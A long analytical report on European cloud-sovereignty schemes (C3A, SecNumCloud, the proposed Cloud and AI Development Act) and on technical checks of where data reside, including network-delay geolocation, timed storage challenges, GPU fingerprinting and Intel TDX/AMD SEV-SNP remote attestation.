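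CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, objects that C3A does not protect customers from American law. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that the objection concerns subcontractors. The main provider must be under European control, but a subcontractor needs only a registered main branch in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. A German company could therefore meet the criteria while running its service on the machines of an American company's German subsidiary, and an American court could order the parent to hand over the data. C3A requires the provider to analyse the risk of such foreign access once a year but not to reduce it. CISPE adds that the analysis considers only information that customers generate, so it omits metadata, telemetry and account information, although C3A's location criterion does cover account and derived data.

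CISPE also criticises a requirement to keep a daily copy of the source code in the EU and to be able to patch the software independently. It says a project like Delos, a German cloud from SAP and Microsoft, could get that access from a global software company, but no medium-sized European firm could.

Luise Kranich, who heads the BSI's technology strategy department, has defended the approach by arguing that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and that C3A is meant to make dependencies controllable. The BSI showed the draft to American companies beforehand as a stress test. Kranich explained, "If they say: 'You can do that,' then we are not strict enough."

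This defence doesn't answer CISPE's legal point that location criteria won't stop an American court if a subcontractor with an American parent can read the records. CISPE's members do compete with the American companies, and the association promotes its own badge. Under CISPE's *Principles for Sovereign and Resilient Cloud Services* (2026), the badge requires certified European ownership and control of the provider, and parties in the region must have exclusive control of the data and critical assets. A buyer mainly worried about foreign warrants could use C3A and add one sentence extending the ownership requirement to every subcontractor that can access readable data.

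### France's SecNumCloud

France has used certification. According to heise, the French approach for public administration always involves a French company. S3NS, which Thales runs with Google's technology, obtained certification under France's SecNumCloud requirements in December 2025. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and the BSI published a joint statement on cloud sovereignty criteria in November 2025 (ANSSI (2025)).

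A SecNumCloud certificate is therefore compatible with American software. It is useful evidence about the operator and its security, but a buyer worried about updates stopping needs to ask separately about Google. The certificate could soon matter outside France too, because the Commission's proposed law would accept national certificates until an EU-wide one exists.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

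The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. If it passes, public bodies could normally buy only cloud services that a national authority has recognised at one of four "Union assurance levels". Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Control of the provider | Staff and support | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign owners allowed, unless their country's law makes the provider report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | The provider |
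| 2 | Foreign owners allowed, if the provider shows that they cannot reach the data or disrupt the service | All in the EU | An independent auditor |
| 3 | EU control only, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens; support staff also live in the EU | An independent auditor |
| 4 | EU control only, including control over the software | EU citizens; support staff also live in the EU | An independent auditor |

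At every level, customer data, including metadata and telemetry, must stay in the EU, though the three lower levels allow an exception when the public body explicitly requires one. This is much better than "data stay in Europe", but two of the criteria seem to conflict. Under one criterion at levels 2 and 3, telemetry may leave the EU if the customer requires it. Under another, data generated by using the service may not leave "in any case". If a ministry wanted a security firm in London to monitor its login records, the first criterion would allow it but the second seems to forbid it, and an auditor would have to guess which prevails.

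For level 1, the provider assesses itself, publishes a statement of conformity, and sends the statement and its evidence to the national authority, which has 60 days to examine them. Statements from small and medium-sized providers take effect in every member state without prior examination. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for Open Future, estimates that about 70% of public sector activities fall under level 1. If that is right, most public services would rely on the kind of self-declaration that burdened the Commission's evaluators, and some of those declarations would go unread until something went wrong.

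For the other levels, the provider chooses and pays an auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the year before the audit. If the auditor's opinion is positive, it goes to the national authority with all the evidence. Other member states then have 60 days to object. The provider must submit the report for review every year and report any material change as soon as possible. Under the European Commission's proposal, authorities could inspect premises and impose fines, and customers could claim compensation.

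The most demanding requirement applies to a foreign-owned provider at level 2, which must show the auditor that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data. An American subsidiary will have difficulty showing that it is legally unable to comply, because its parent remains subject to American courts. It would presumably have to rely on a technical barrier, such as keys that only the customer holds. The provider must also show that it will tell the public body about any such request, which an American secrecy order could forbid.

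Irion and Warso nevertheless expect level 2 to leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American providers. They also criticise the criteria for excluding hardware. The exclusion does have a practical advantage, because a European company that buys American chips can reach level 4 but not SEAL-4.

Levels 2 to 4 also depend on an EU cybersecurity certificate for cloud services that does not exist yet. The think tank ECIPE (2023) reported that a draft of the certification scheme would have limited its highest grade to companies with headquarters in the EU. Level 4 requires the highest grade, so the final scheme could affect who qualifies for that level.

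The act is still a proposal. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as legislation in progress, supported by several EU stakeholders but criticised as discriminatory, mostly from outside the EU. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington expects the assurance levels to be one of the main disputes between Parliament and the member states. A buyer can use the criteria in a contract now, but the final act may change them.

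### What the auditor sees

The schemes have requirements that look fairly similar, but they differ more in the evidence a provider must produce to show where data are.

| Scheme | Evidence about location | Who examines it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | Answers to a questionnaire, supporting documents, public information | The buyer | Bidders describe themselves |
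| C3A | Locations that the customer can check for itself, plus audit evidence | The customer and an auditor | Customers may choose a weak set of criteria |
| Act, level 1 | A statement of conformity and the documents behind it | The national authority, except for smaller providers | Little outside scrutiny |
| Act, levels 2 to 4 | Street addresses, equipment records, access logs, data-flow diagrams | An auditor, then the national authority | The provider produces most of the records |

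The list for levels 2 to 4 is the most useful to a buyer because it can go straight into a contract. The provider should give the full street address of every site, including those for backups, disaster recovery and logs. The auditor can compare these addresses with leases, server delivery notes and building entry records. For support, the auditor looks for evidence that administrators can connect only by routes inside the EU. If Microsoft had been required to meet these criteria, the Scottish police would at least have had the addresses of its data centres and a register of its subcontractors.

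The evidence of who owns a provider is much better than the evidence of where the data are. An auditor can check ownership in commercial registers, which the state keeps and the provider can't easily alter. The auditor also sees shareholder agreements and the details of anyone who holds 5% or more. To check location, the auditor depends mainly on the provider's own logs and diagrams. A lease shows that the provider rents a building in Frankfurt, but not that the patient records are there and nowhere else.

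The Commission's list of example evidence that all data remain in the EU includes contracts, among them "data residency contractual agreements". An auditor who accepted a residency agreement as proof of residency would be treating a promise as proof that it was kept. Buyers who reuse the list should remove that item.

The Commission describes the list as indicative, and auditors may ask for anything else they need. The list doesn't require any measurement that the provider doesn't control, but an auditor could add one, such as timing how quickly the servers at a listed address respond.

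## Measuring a machine's location by network delay

Timing a server's replies is one of the few ways to check its location without relying on the operator's records. The customer sends the machine a short message, measures the time until the answer arrives (the round-trip time), and uses it to calculate the machine's maximum possible distance.

### From a round trip to a circle

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in an optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the greatest possible distance is

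distance = ½ × t × 200 km = 100t km

On a map, this limit is a circle around the measuring point, or probe, with the machine somewhere inside it. The machine is usually much nearer than the edge, because cables take detours and every router on the way adds a little time. For example, *D-GATE* (2023), a paper on enforcing rules about where people may use data, reports a delay of 18.5 ms from a data centre in Paris to one in Madrid. The formula gives a maximum of 1,850 km, but the real distance is 1,052 km. The delay to a neighbouring data centre in the same Paris cluster was 0.668 ms, which gives a maximum of 67 km, so the method can't show which building a machine is in.

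Suppose the hospital in Munich rents a server that the operator says is in Frankfurt, and a probe in Frankfurt gets an answer in 5 ms. The server must then be within 500 km of Frankfurt, which rules out London, Dublin and Virginia. But Paris is about 480 km from Frankfurt and Zurich about 300 km, so the measurement can't prove that the server is in Germany. The nearest point outside Germany, in Alsace, is roughly 130 km away, so a single probe in Frankfurt would need an answer within about 1.3 ms to prove that.

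More probes help because the machine must lie inside every circle. If a probe in Munich gets an answer in 4 ms and one in Hamburg in 6 ms, the Munich circle excludes Paris and the Hamburg circle excludes Zurich. Strasbourg and Prague are inside all three circles. One probe in the same city as the server would narrow the location more than another dozen at this distance.

The figure of 100 km per millisecond applies to fibre. Satellites that relay signals by laser can exceed it, since light travels faster in space than in glass. If an operator might use such a link, the safe figure is 150 km per millisecond, half the speed of light in a vacuum. The radius of the hospital's 5 ms circle then grows to 750 km, and proving that the server is in Germany would require an answer within about 0.9 ms.

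### What a slow answer means

Network delay refutes false location claims better than it proves true ones, because it limits a server to a circle around the probe without showing where in the circle the server is. If a probe in Virginia gets an answer in 2 ms, the server is within 200 km of Virginia, and a claim that it is in Frankfurt is false. Sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs), who advertise servers in many countries, have failed this kind of test. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (Izhikevich, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Weinberg and colleagues timed about 2,000 proxy and VPN servers and found that at least a third of the VPNs had falsified their locations.

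An operator lying about a server's location can't make a signal travel faster, as Peterson, Gondree and Beverly note in *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty*, but it can avoid being refuted by delaying its replies. If the server in Virginia holds every reply for 80 ms, even a probe next door can only place it within 8,000 km, which includes Frankfurt. The measurement then neither proves nor disproves the claim that the server is in Frankfurt.

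The hospital's contract should require the operator to answer a probe placed near the promised address within a set time, and should count a slow or missing answer as a failure. Delaying replies then only hurts the operator. Congestion will sometimes slow an honest operator's replies, so the hospital should judge the fastest of many. Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the fastest reply best indicates the real distance.

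### The rented-GPU study

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. They assumed that the provider might supply a different chip from the one advertised, move the customer's job to another machine or lie about the data centre. They had only an ordinary customer's access, so they could run programs on the chip but couldn't inspect the machine.

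In one test, the provider gave the machine's location as Sofia. Alpay and Alpay tried to measure the network delay between the machine and 48 points of known position, and got results for 30. They then checked whether other cities, the decoys, also fitted the measurements. Two later tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, called probes, hosted by volunteers and organisations. The rented machine with Nvidia's B200 chip didn't respond to ping, the usual tool for timing a connection, so the probes sent messages to an open network port instead.

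| Test | Points with usable results | Tightest circle | Distance from claimed site | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Claimed site fits, but so does Reykjavik | 9 of 11 |
| V100 chip, RIPE Atlas | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 chip, RIPE Atlas | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The difference in precision comes almost entirely from the nearest probe. The Sofia test's radius of 3,168 km corresponds to a round trip of nearly 32 ms, so no measuring point was close enough to narrow down the location much. In the B200 test, the nearest RIPE Atlas probe measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km. The V100 test had almost as many probes, but the nearest usable one was farther away, and the result was about six times less precise. A buyer judging such a check should therefore ask for the shortest round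 trip rather than the number of probes.

The 44 km figure seems to be the distance between the claimed site and the best estimate of the machine's position, so the firm limit on the machine's location is the 79 km circle. That circle is small enough to identify a metropolitan area, but it could still cross a border.

The decoy scores are less impressive than they look. The cities rejected in the Sofia test included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, but a provider cheating on a European contract is more likely to use Belgrade or London. The count is also slightly off, because the results list only ten decoys, nine of which failed. Alpay and Alpay ruled out the tenth, Reykjavik, because the machine's traffic entered a large delivery network at Sofia and its internet address belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company. This is reasonable evidence against a careless provider, but a dishonest one could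 route traffic through Bulgaria to a machine elsewhere.

### A fingerprint for the chip

Timing a connection locates the machine that answers, which may not be the one running the customer's job, so Alpay and Alpay also fingerprinted each chip. A GPU has many processing blocks (170 on the RTX 5090) that share its memory. Blocks with a longer path to a given part of the memory take slightly longer to read from it. The customer's program makes each block read from a series of addresses and records the clock cycles in a table. The customer makes one table when the rental starts and compares later tables with it.

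The tables were very stable. Over six hours at full load, an RTX 5090 produced 358 of them, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025% of the average read time. Using the readings from one block, a simple classifier always distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. But these are different products, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence about two chips of the same model. A provider that wanted to swap chips unnoticed would presumably use the same model.

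The program can also detect the wrong type of chip. The B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and a read that crosses the join takes 30 cycles longer. The older V100 shows no such division, so a provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would be easy to catch.

Alpay and Alpay combine the fingerprint and the location measurements in one certificate, which is protected by cryptographic hashes and can be checked by anyone, even without a GPU. They argue that this defeats a relay attack, in which a machine forwards a check to another machine that answers for it. A substitute machine near the probe could reply quickly, but it couldn't reproduce the original chip's table.

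The timing and fingerprint measurements could come from different machines. The RIPE Atlas probes timed messages to an open network port, and ordinary network software answers such messages without using the GPU. A provider could keep a cheap server near the claimed site to answer the probes and forward the customer's program to the real chip in another country. The timing would look right, and the fingerprint would match because the program would run on the right chip. The hashes show that nobody altered the measurements afterwards, but not that the same machine produced both. Proving that would take a timed reply that only the chip could give, for example one signed with a key inside it.

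### Measuring from inside the rented machine

A customer can also run the test in the other direction and measure the delay from a rented virtual machine to known points. Ider and Laurent's *GeoFINDR* (2025) uses this approach because a probe on the internet may reach only the operator's proxy, a machine that passes traffic on to the real one. Their program looks for RIPE Atlas devices whose delays resemble those of the virtual machine, then averages the devices' positions.

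Unlike the circle, which is a limit, the result is an estimate, and it is much less reliable against a dishonest operator. The same internet delay can correspond to very different distances. For one RIPE Atlas device, round trips of about 20 ms corresponded to actual distances from 250 to 1,100 km.

Ider and Laurent tested the program on a computer at their campus in Évry, south of Paris, declaring 24 positions for the computer, only one of them true. With RIPE Atlas devices nearby, the estimate was on average about 22 km off, whichever city they declared. They then removed all the devices around Paris, leaving the nearest in Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 km away. The average error rose to 164 km for the false declarations and 304 km for the true one. The estimates were still accurate enough to show that a machine declared to be in Tokyo was really in western Europe.

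However, nobody tried to fool the program by manipulating the delays. The only false information in each test was the starting position. The computer was also not a virtual machine in a commercial cloud. Ider and Laurent say they still need to test the program against tricks such as private fibre and VPN tunnels.

### Timed challenges on stored files

Finding the server doesn't show that the hospital's records are on it. The hospital could check the server's location and then, separately, check that the operator still has the files. Peterson and colleagues objected that this would establish only two disconnected facts. A server would be in Frankfurt and an intact copy would exist somewhere, but the server might be fetching it from Virginia. They proposed timing the request for the data itself, in these steps:

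1. The hospital splits its files into small blocks. For each block, it uses a secret key to calculate a short tag, and it uploads the blocks and tags together.
2. At a later date, it picks blocks at random, asks for them and times each reply.
3. It recalculates the tags with its key. The operator can't invent a block with a valid tag, so a correct reply shows that the operator has the data, and a quick one shows that the data are near.

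The server only has to look up data and send them, because any calculation would take a variable amount of time and give a dishonest operator something to speed up. The sample can be small. If the operator had moved 1% of the blocks to Virginia, 300 random requests would include at least one moved block about 95% of the time.

Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, studied a related promise, that an operator keeps copies in several places. Their model correctly identified which site of CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, was serving test machines across the continental United States. In later work on the same problem in decentralised storage, *GoAT* (2021) defines a proof that a file lies within a strict geographic boundary. A hospital could use such a test to check that its backups are in a second city.

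The main obstacle is that disk reads are slow and vary in duration. A hard drive has to move a mechanical arm to find a block, and the drives that Dang, Purwanto and Chang used in *Proofs of Data Residency* took 12 to 15 ms on average, longer than a signal needs to cross Germany and return. If reads from a local disk take between 10 and 15 ms, the customer has to accept answers up to 15 ms to avoid accusing an honest operator. But whenever a read takes only 10 ms, a dishonest operator has 5 ms left, enough for a network round trip to a disk 500 km away.

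Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, a proposal for locating export-controlled AI chips, express this as a formula:

hidden distance = 100 km × (time limit − fastest honest answer)

with both times in milliseconds. An operator can increase the hidden distance by using faster equipment than it admits to. If the contract specifies hard drives but the operator keeps the files abroad on flash storage, which has no moving parts, a read takes a fraction of a millisecond. Nearly all of the 15 ms is then available for travel, enough for almost 1,500 km. Virginia would still be too far, but Dublin would not. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme gives no assurance in this case, although they think operators are unlikely to go to the expense.

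Each request in the scheme asks for a single 64-byte block, because a dishonest operator could split a larger block among several remote servers and fetch the pieces at the same time. A block this small also usually sits within one disk sector, so honest read times vary less. In one version, the timer runs on the storage server, inside a protected part of an Intel processor, so the measurement excludes internet delay. With 300 requests, moving the timer there made the chance of accepting a dishonest server more than ten times smaller, though it was already below one in a hundred million. These rates depend on the assumption that remote storage is slower than local storage.

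Buyers of ordinary cloud storage may find these methods hard to apply. Peterson and colleagues concede that timed challenges may not suit services designed to be slow, such as tape archives. Even for faster services, the operator would have to promise a response time as well as a location.

### Relays, forged replies and misplaced probes

A relay is easy to detect when the distant machine has to produce the answer. If a server in Frankfurt forwards each question to Virginia, about 6,500 km away, the reply arrives at least 65 ms late. A relay goes undetected when the added delay is within the margin the test allows, or when the server in Frankfurt can answer without contacting Virginia, as it can with a ping, which any machine can answer.

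To prevent this, the hospital can send a fresh random number each time and require the machine to sign it with a key that the hospital installed. The operator can't prepare the reply in advance, and a front machine without the key can't sign the number. But an operator that can read the rented machine's memory can copy the key to Frankfurt, so the key has to be in hardware that the operator can't open.

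Unsigned replies also weaken the rule that an operator can only add delay. When a program inside a virtual machine in Virginia pings a device in Frankfurt, the operator's network can intercept the message and answer it within a millisecond. The measurement would then wrongly place the program near Frankfurt. Some internet providers already answer queries meant for the root servers at the top of the internet's address book. Izhikevich and colleagues had to remove such replies from their data.

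The same researchers found that the probes' registered positions are sometimes wrong. RIPE Atlas had 14,405 active devices in 183 countries in April 2026. Each host marks the device's position on a map and has to update it after a move. Izhikevich and colleagues compared the devices' round-trip times to the root servers with the distances implied by their registered positions. They counted a device as misplaced only if, from its registered position, its signals would have had to travel faster than light in fibre to reach servers run by two different organisations. Between January 2019 and April 2026, 731 devices, or 2.4% of the total for that period, failed this test at some point. About half of them were probably at least 1,000 km from their registered position. One device remained registered in Germany for more than a year after its delays showed that it was near Bangkok, until its host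 changed the position to Brunei in April 2023.

The real number is probably higher, since the test can't detect a device that has moved only a short distance. Devices in the networks of hosting companies were about two and a half times as likely to fail the test. This matters for cloud buyers because the probes closest to a cloud server will often be in those networks.

A probe registered in the wrong place can cause both false alarms and missed violations. If a probe registered in Tokyo is really in Frankfurt, its short round trips to a server in Frankfurt make the server's true location look impossible. This seems to have happened in the B200 test, where one of 169 probes reported a round trip of under a millisecond from a distant registered position. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it contradicted all the others. If a probe registered in Frankfurt is really in Virginia, it makes a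 server in Virginia appear to be in Germany, and there may be few nearby probes to contradict it. A dishonest operator could host such a probe on purpose.

Taking the majority result among probes helps in areas that have many of them. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes such a system, and one of its protocols stayed more than 95% accurate when a minority of the measuring points exaggerated distances. For a single contract, it's simpler for the hospital to place its own device in a building near the promised address, and Ider and Laurent also recommend that auditors set up their own measuring points. The hospital then knows where the probe is, so a sub-millisecond reply from the server is evidence that the server is nearby.

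### Copies elsewhere

Timing can't reveal a second copy of the data abroad. Peterson and colleagues leave that problem out because, they say, tracking every copy would require total control of the network. They argue that an operator who moves data abroad usually does so to save money, and that keeping a local copy to pass the test would cancel the saving.

That argument is fair for an operator trying to cut its storage bill, but it doesn't cover one that copies data abroad by mistake, as TikTok says it did, or keeps a backup in another country for safety. It also doesn't cover a copy that an American parent company makes to comply with a warrant. Ider and Laurent, by contrast, call locating data in a cloud pointless because clouds routinely duplicate data. They locate the virtual machine instead, because the data are decrypted there.

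## Checking what code is running with remote attestation

The hospital's server has to decrypt patient records before it can search or update them, and they stay unencrypted in its memory while it works. The operator controls the machine and can normally read that memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running software in a part of the processor that encrypts its memory, so the host's own software can't read it. Remote attestation lets the hospital check from Munich that the machine works this way, and which software it has loaded, before sending anything that could decrypt the records.

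The German certification body gematik already requires this kind of protection for electronic patient records, among other uses, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential computing at Microsoft, AWS and Google. Gematik wants the infrastructure provider to be technically unable to reach the keys.

### Confidential virtual machines

A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines, each acting as a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the operator's program that creates them and shares out the hardware, can normally read and change everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts all of the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The processor also detects tampering with the encrypted contents.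 The hospital can still run an ordinary Linux system and its usual programs inside. The main commercial versions are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel, lists the attackers that TDX should keep out, including the hypervisor, the host's operating system and start-up firmware, and other customers' virtual machines. TDX does not guarantee that the virtual machine will keep running, because the hypervisor can always refuse it memory or processor time. Confidential computing therefore helps with the access promise but not with continuity. It also isn't designed to stop someone who physically tampers with the memory chips, which matters most when the customer doesn't know whose building the machine is in.

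Everything inside the virtual machine still has to be trustworthy. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that a TDX customer trusts a complete operating system and its services, whereas Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program with much less code around it. The customer also has to encrypt the disk, because TDX protects only memory. If the hospital leaves a remote login open inside its virtual machine, anyone with the password can still read the records.

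### A quote, field by field

Attestation depends on measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, a short string that changes completely if a single byte of the original changes. TDX records a launch hash, called MRTD, when it creates the virtual machine. This covers the virtual firmware, the first code to run. Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what loads afterwards. Software can't write a value of its choice into a runtime register. It can only extend the register:

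new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here SHA-384 is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and their order. If the operator substitutes an operating system kernel that copies patient records to a hidden folder, the register ends up with the wrong value, and nothing that loads later can restore the correct one.

The quote is the signed report that carries these values to the hospital. Intel's specification lists its fields, of which the following matter most.

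| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, usually the virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | 48 bytes | Firmware settings |
| RTMR1 | 48 bytes | Operating system kernel |
| RTMR2 | 48 bytes | Boot settings or applications, depending on the set-up |
| RTMR3 | 48 bytes | Left free, for example for programs started later |
| MRSEAM | 48 bytes | Hash of the TDX module, Intel's software that manages confidential virtual machines |
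| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Version numbers of the parts of TDX that Intel patches |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 bytes | Settings, including whether debugging is on |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Anything the virtual machine chooses to include |

Descriptions of the runtime registers differ. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) puts the kernel's start-up parameters in RTMR1, while Eisoldt and colleagues put them in RTMR2. A hospital that calculates its expected values by the wrong convention will reject a good machine, so it needs to know what its firmware records in each register.

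### From a random number to a decryption key

The hospital keeps the records on an encrypted disk in the cloud and the disk's key in Munich. When the virtual machine starts, the exchange can go like this:

1. The hospital generates a fresh random number and sends it to the virtual machine. A quote made yesterday can't contain today's number.
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, a private one that never leaves its encrypted memory and a public one. It hashes the random number together with the public key, puts the result in REPORTDATA and asks the TDX module for a report. The module adds the hashes and version numbers.
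3. A small signing program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks that the report comes from the same physical machine and signs it. The signed report is the quote, which the virtual machine sends to the hospital along with its public key.
4. The hospital follows the chain of signatures. The quoting enclave's key carries a signature from a key that belongs to that particular processor, and Intel has certified the processor's key. An unbroken chain means that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote.
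5. The hospital compares the version numbers in the quote with Intel's list of patch levels.
6. It compares MRTD and the runtime registers with the values it expects, recalculates the hash in REPORTDATA, and makes sure that debugging is off. With debugging on, the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory even though all the hashes look right.
7. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the disk key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine can decrypt it.

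The last step makes attestation worthwhile because an operator that changes the firmware or the kernel gets an encrypted disk without the key. Under the hospital's contract, an auditor might discover a breach months later.

Intel's software for checking quotes can return eleven results, and only one of them means that it found no problems. Others mean that the machine needs a patch or a different configuration, or that Intel has revoked its certificate. One result, "relaunch advised", means that the operator patched TDX while the virtual machine was running. The virtual machine is safe now, but it may have been exposed before the patch, so the hospital has to decide whether to restart it and change its keys.

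The hospital can't take a key back from a running machine. It can ask for another quote every hour, but the hashes cover only software that the system has recorded. If an administrator logs in and installs a program that isn't recorded in a register, the next quote will contain the same hashes as the last one. The approved system should therefore either allow no logins or record each new program in RTMR3 before running it.

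### AMD processors

AMD's SEV-SNP works in much the same way, with a separate security processor on the chip that signs the report. The report has 64 bytes for a random number or a public key, as Intel's does. Unlike Intel's, it has no runtime registers, and its launch hash typically covers only the virtual firmware, so a customer could verify the hash and still know nothing about the operating system.

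The usual remedy is measured direct boot. The hypervisor hashes the kernel, its start-up settings and the initial file system, and places the hashes in a table inside the virtual firmware before launch. The launch hash covers this table, and the firmware checks each component against the table. If a malicious hypervisor supplies an altered kernel, the firmware will detect a mismatch unless the table contains the altered kernel's hash, in which case the launch hash won't match the expected value. This works well for software loaded at the start, but it can't record anything that happens later.

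An AMD processor also signs its reports with either a key unique to the chip or a key belonging to the cloud company. The company key stays the same when the company moves a customer's virtual machine to another server. AWS uses the company key, so its customers can tell that a report came from one of AWS's processors, but not which one.

### Graphics processors

GPUs are separate chips outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor. They also produce their own signed report, so a hospital that uses an AI model to summarise records has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

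A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the procedure. The customer's software generates a random number, and a small controller on the GPU returns signed measurements. The software checks the GPU's certificate, including whether Nvidia has revoked it, and then checks the signature. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values for the driver and the GPU's built-in firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results, including the driver and firmware versions and whether the random number and measurements match.

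The software inside the confidential virtual machine should check the GPU's attestation report before it sends the GPU any data. The virtual machine's own hashes cover that software, so the hospital can confirm that it runs the check. A developer can easily leave out a step, because the GPU doesn't enter its ready state automatically after a successful attestation, according to the documentation for Nvidia's attestation tools. The GPU's report doesn't identify the AI model, so identifying the model takes a further check.

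### The cost in speed

Homomorphic encryption is a purely mathematical alternative that computes on data without decrypting them. According to Chrapek and colleagues, it can take up to 10,000 times the normal running time, so hardware protection is the only practical choice for large AI models. Recent measurements on language models show that the overhead of hardware protection depends heavily on the set-up.

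| Study | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor with TDX, no GPU | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors with TDX, no GPU | 12–24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia H100 on Google Cloud | 15.0% and 17.5%, for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200s, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200s, standard software | 30–40% |
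| Asad and Grunseid | Eight Nvidia B200s, training a model | 10–13% |

The figures for a single Intel processor overstate the overhead for cloud customers, because Chrapek and colleagues compare TDX with a machine that has no virtualisation. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, which the hospital would otherwise rent, TDX's overhead was 3–7%.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report that throughput "drops by 17.7% and 21.1%", but they divided by the confidential machine's speed instead of the non-confidential machine's. The actual drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. The original figures show how much extra capacity a customer would need to make up the loss. The wait for the first word of an answer also rose by 22% and 28%.

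*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains why the figures vary so much. In confidential mode, the GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command from the main processor takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a step of generating text with 181 commands took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the commands were bundled into one, the step took only 4% longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai and presumably prefer low figures, but they also publish the high ones and the settings that cause them.

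None of these tests covers a hospital database, and Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of several hundred percent for some other programs. The hospital should time its own software before it signs a contract.

### Who runs the check

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide explains that anyone can verify a TDX quote, anywhere. The hospital can do it on its own computer in Munich with open-source tools, pay for a third-party service such as Intel's Trust Authority, or rely on the cloud operator's service. Swidowski and colleagues, who all work for Google, say that customers may delegate the verification but must take responsibility for the decision to trust the machine.

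The cloud operator's own attestation service is the most convenient choice but the worst one for checking that operator. Microsoft Azure Attestation compares a virtual machine's report with the customer's policy and returns a signed token. It runs inside an SGX enclave, so customers can attest the service too. But its code is closed, and Microsoft is the only source of the expected hash. A hospital that uses the service to guard against an American court order to Microsoft would still be relying on Microsoft's assurance that it can't read the hospital's records.

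Combined attestation checks the GPU separately from the processor. In Intel's design, Intel's service checks the processor and Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the GPU. Nvidia's service compares the GPU's evidence with reference values and signs a token, much as Microsoft's does. Customers can instead run the comparison locally with Nvidia's tools. Nvidia also documents how to use Trustee, an open-source program that checks evidence and releases keys, but following its instructions sets Trustee up to send GPU evidence to Nvidia's service. A hospital that installs Trustee in Munich to be independent would need to change that setting.

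Even a hospital that does everything itself needs up-to-date lists of patch levels and revoked certificates from Intel. These lists currently expire 30 days after download. If an American export order stopped Intel from supplying Europe, a hospital that insisted on current lists would have to refuse keys to its own servers the next time they restarted. Intel's checking software reports that a list has expired but doesn't fail for that reason alone, so the hospital can decide in advance how long it would keep using an old one. Ageing processors will also stop passing the check when Intel updates the list after it has stopped servicing them, according to a notice from Intel.

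### Where the expected hashes come from

To check a hash in a quote, the hospital needs a reference value to compare it with. For the operating system and its own programs, the hospital can build the software and calculate the hashes itself. The cloud operator usually supplies the reference value for the virtual firmware. Nvidia signs the reference values for its GPUs and publishes them in a central repository.

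If the same company writes the software and publishes its hash, a match shows only that the machine is running what the company says it is running. An independent check needs a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets a byte-for-byte identical file, and so the same hash. A security firm in Munich could then read the firmware's source code, compile it and compare its hash with MRTD. Canonical's *Sovereign clouds* says that without this, attestation provides "cryptographic evidence of an opaque system". Canonical has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells support for an open-source operating system, but the argument is right.

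Eisoldt and colleagues found in early 2025 that none of the big three operators met this standard in full.

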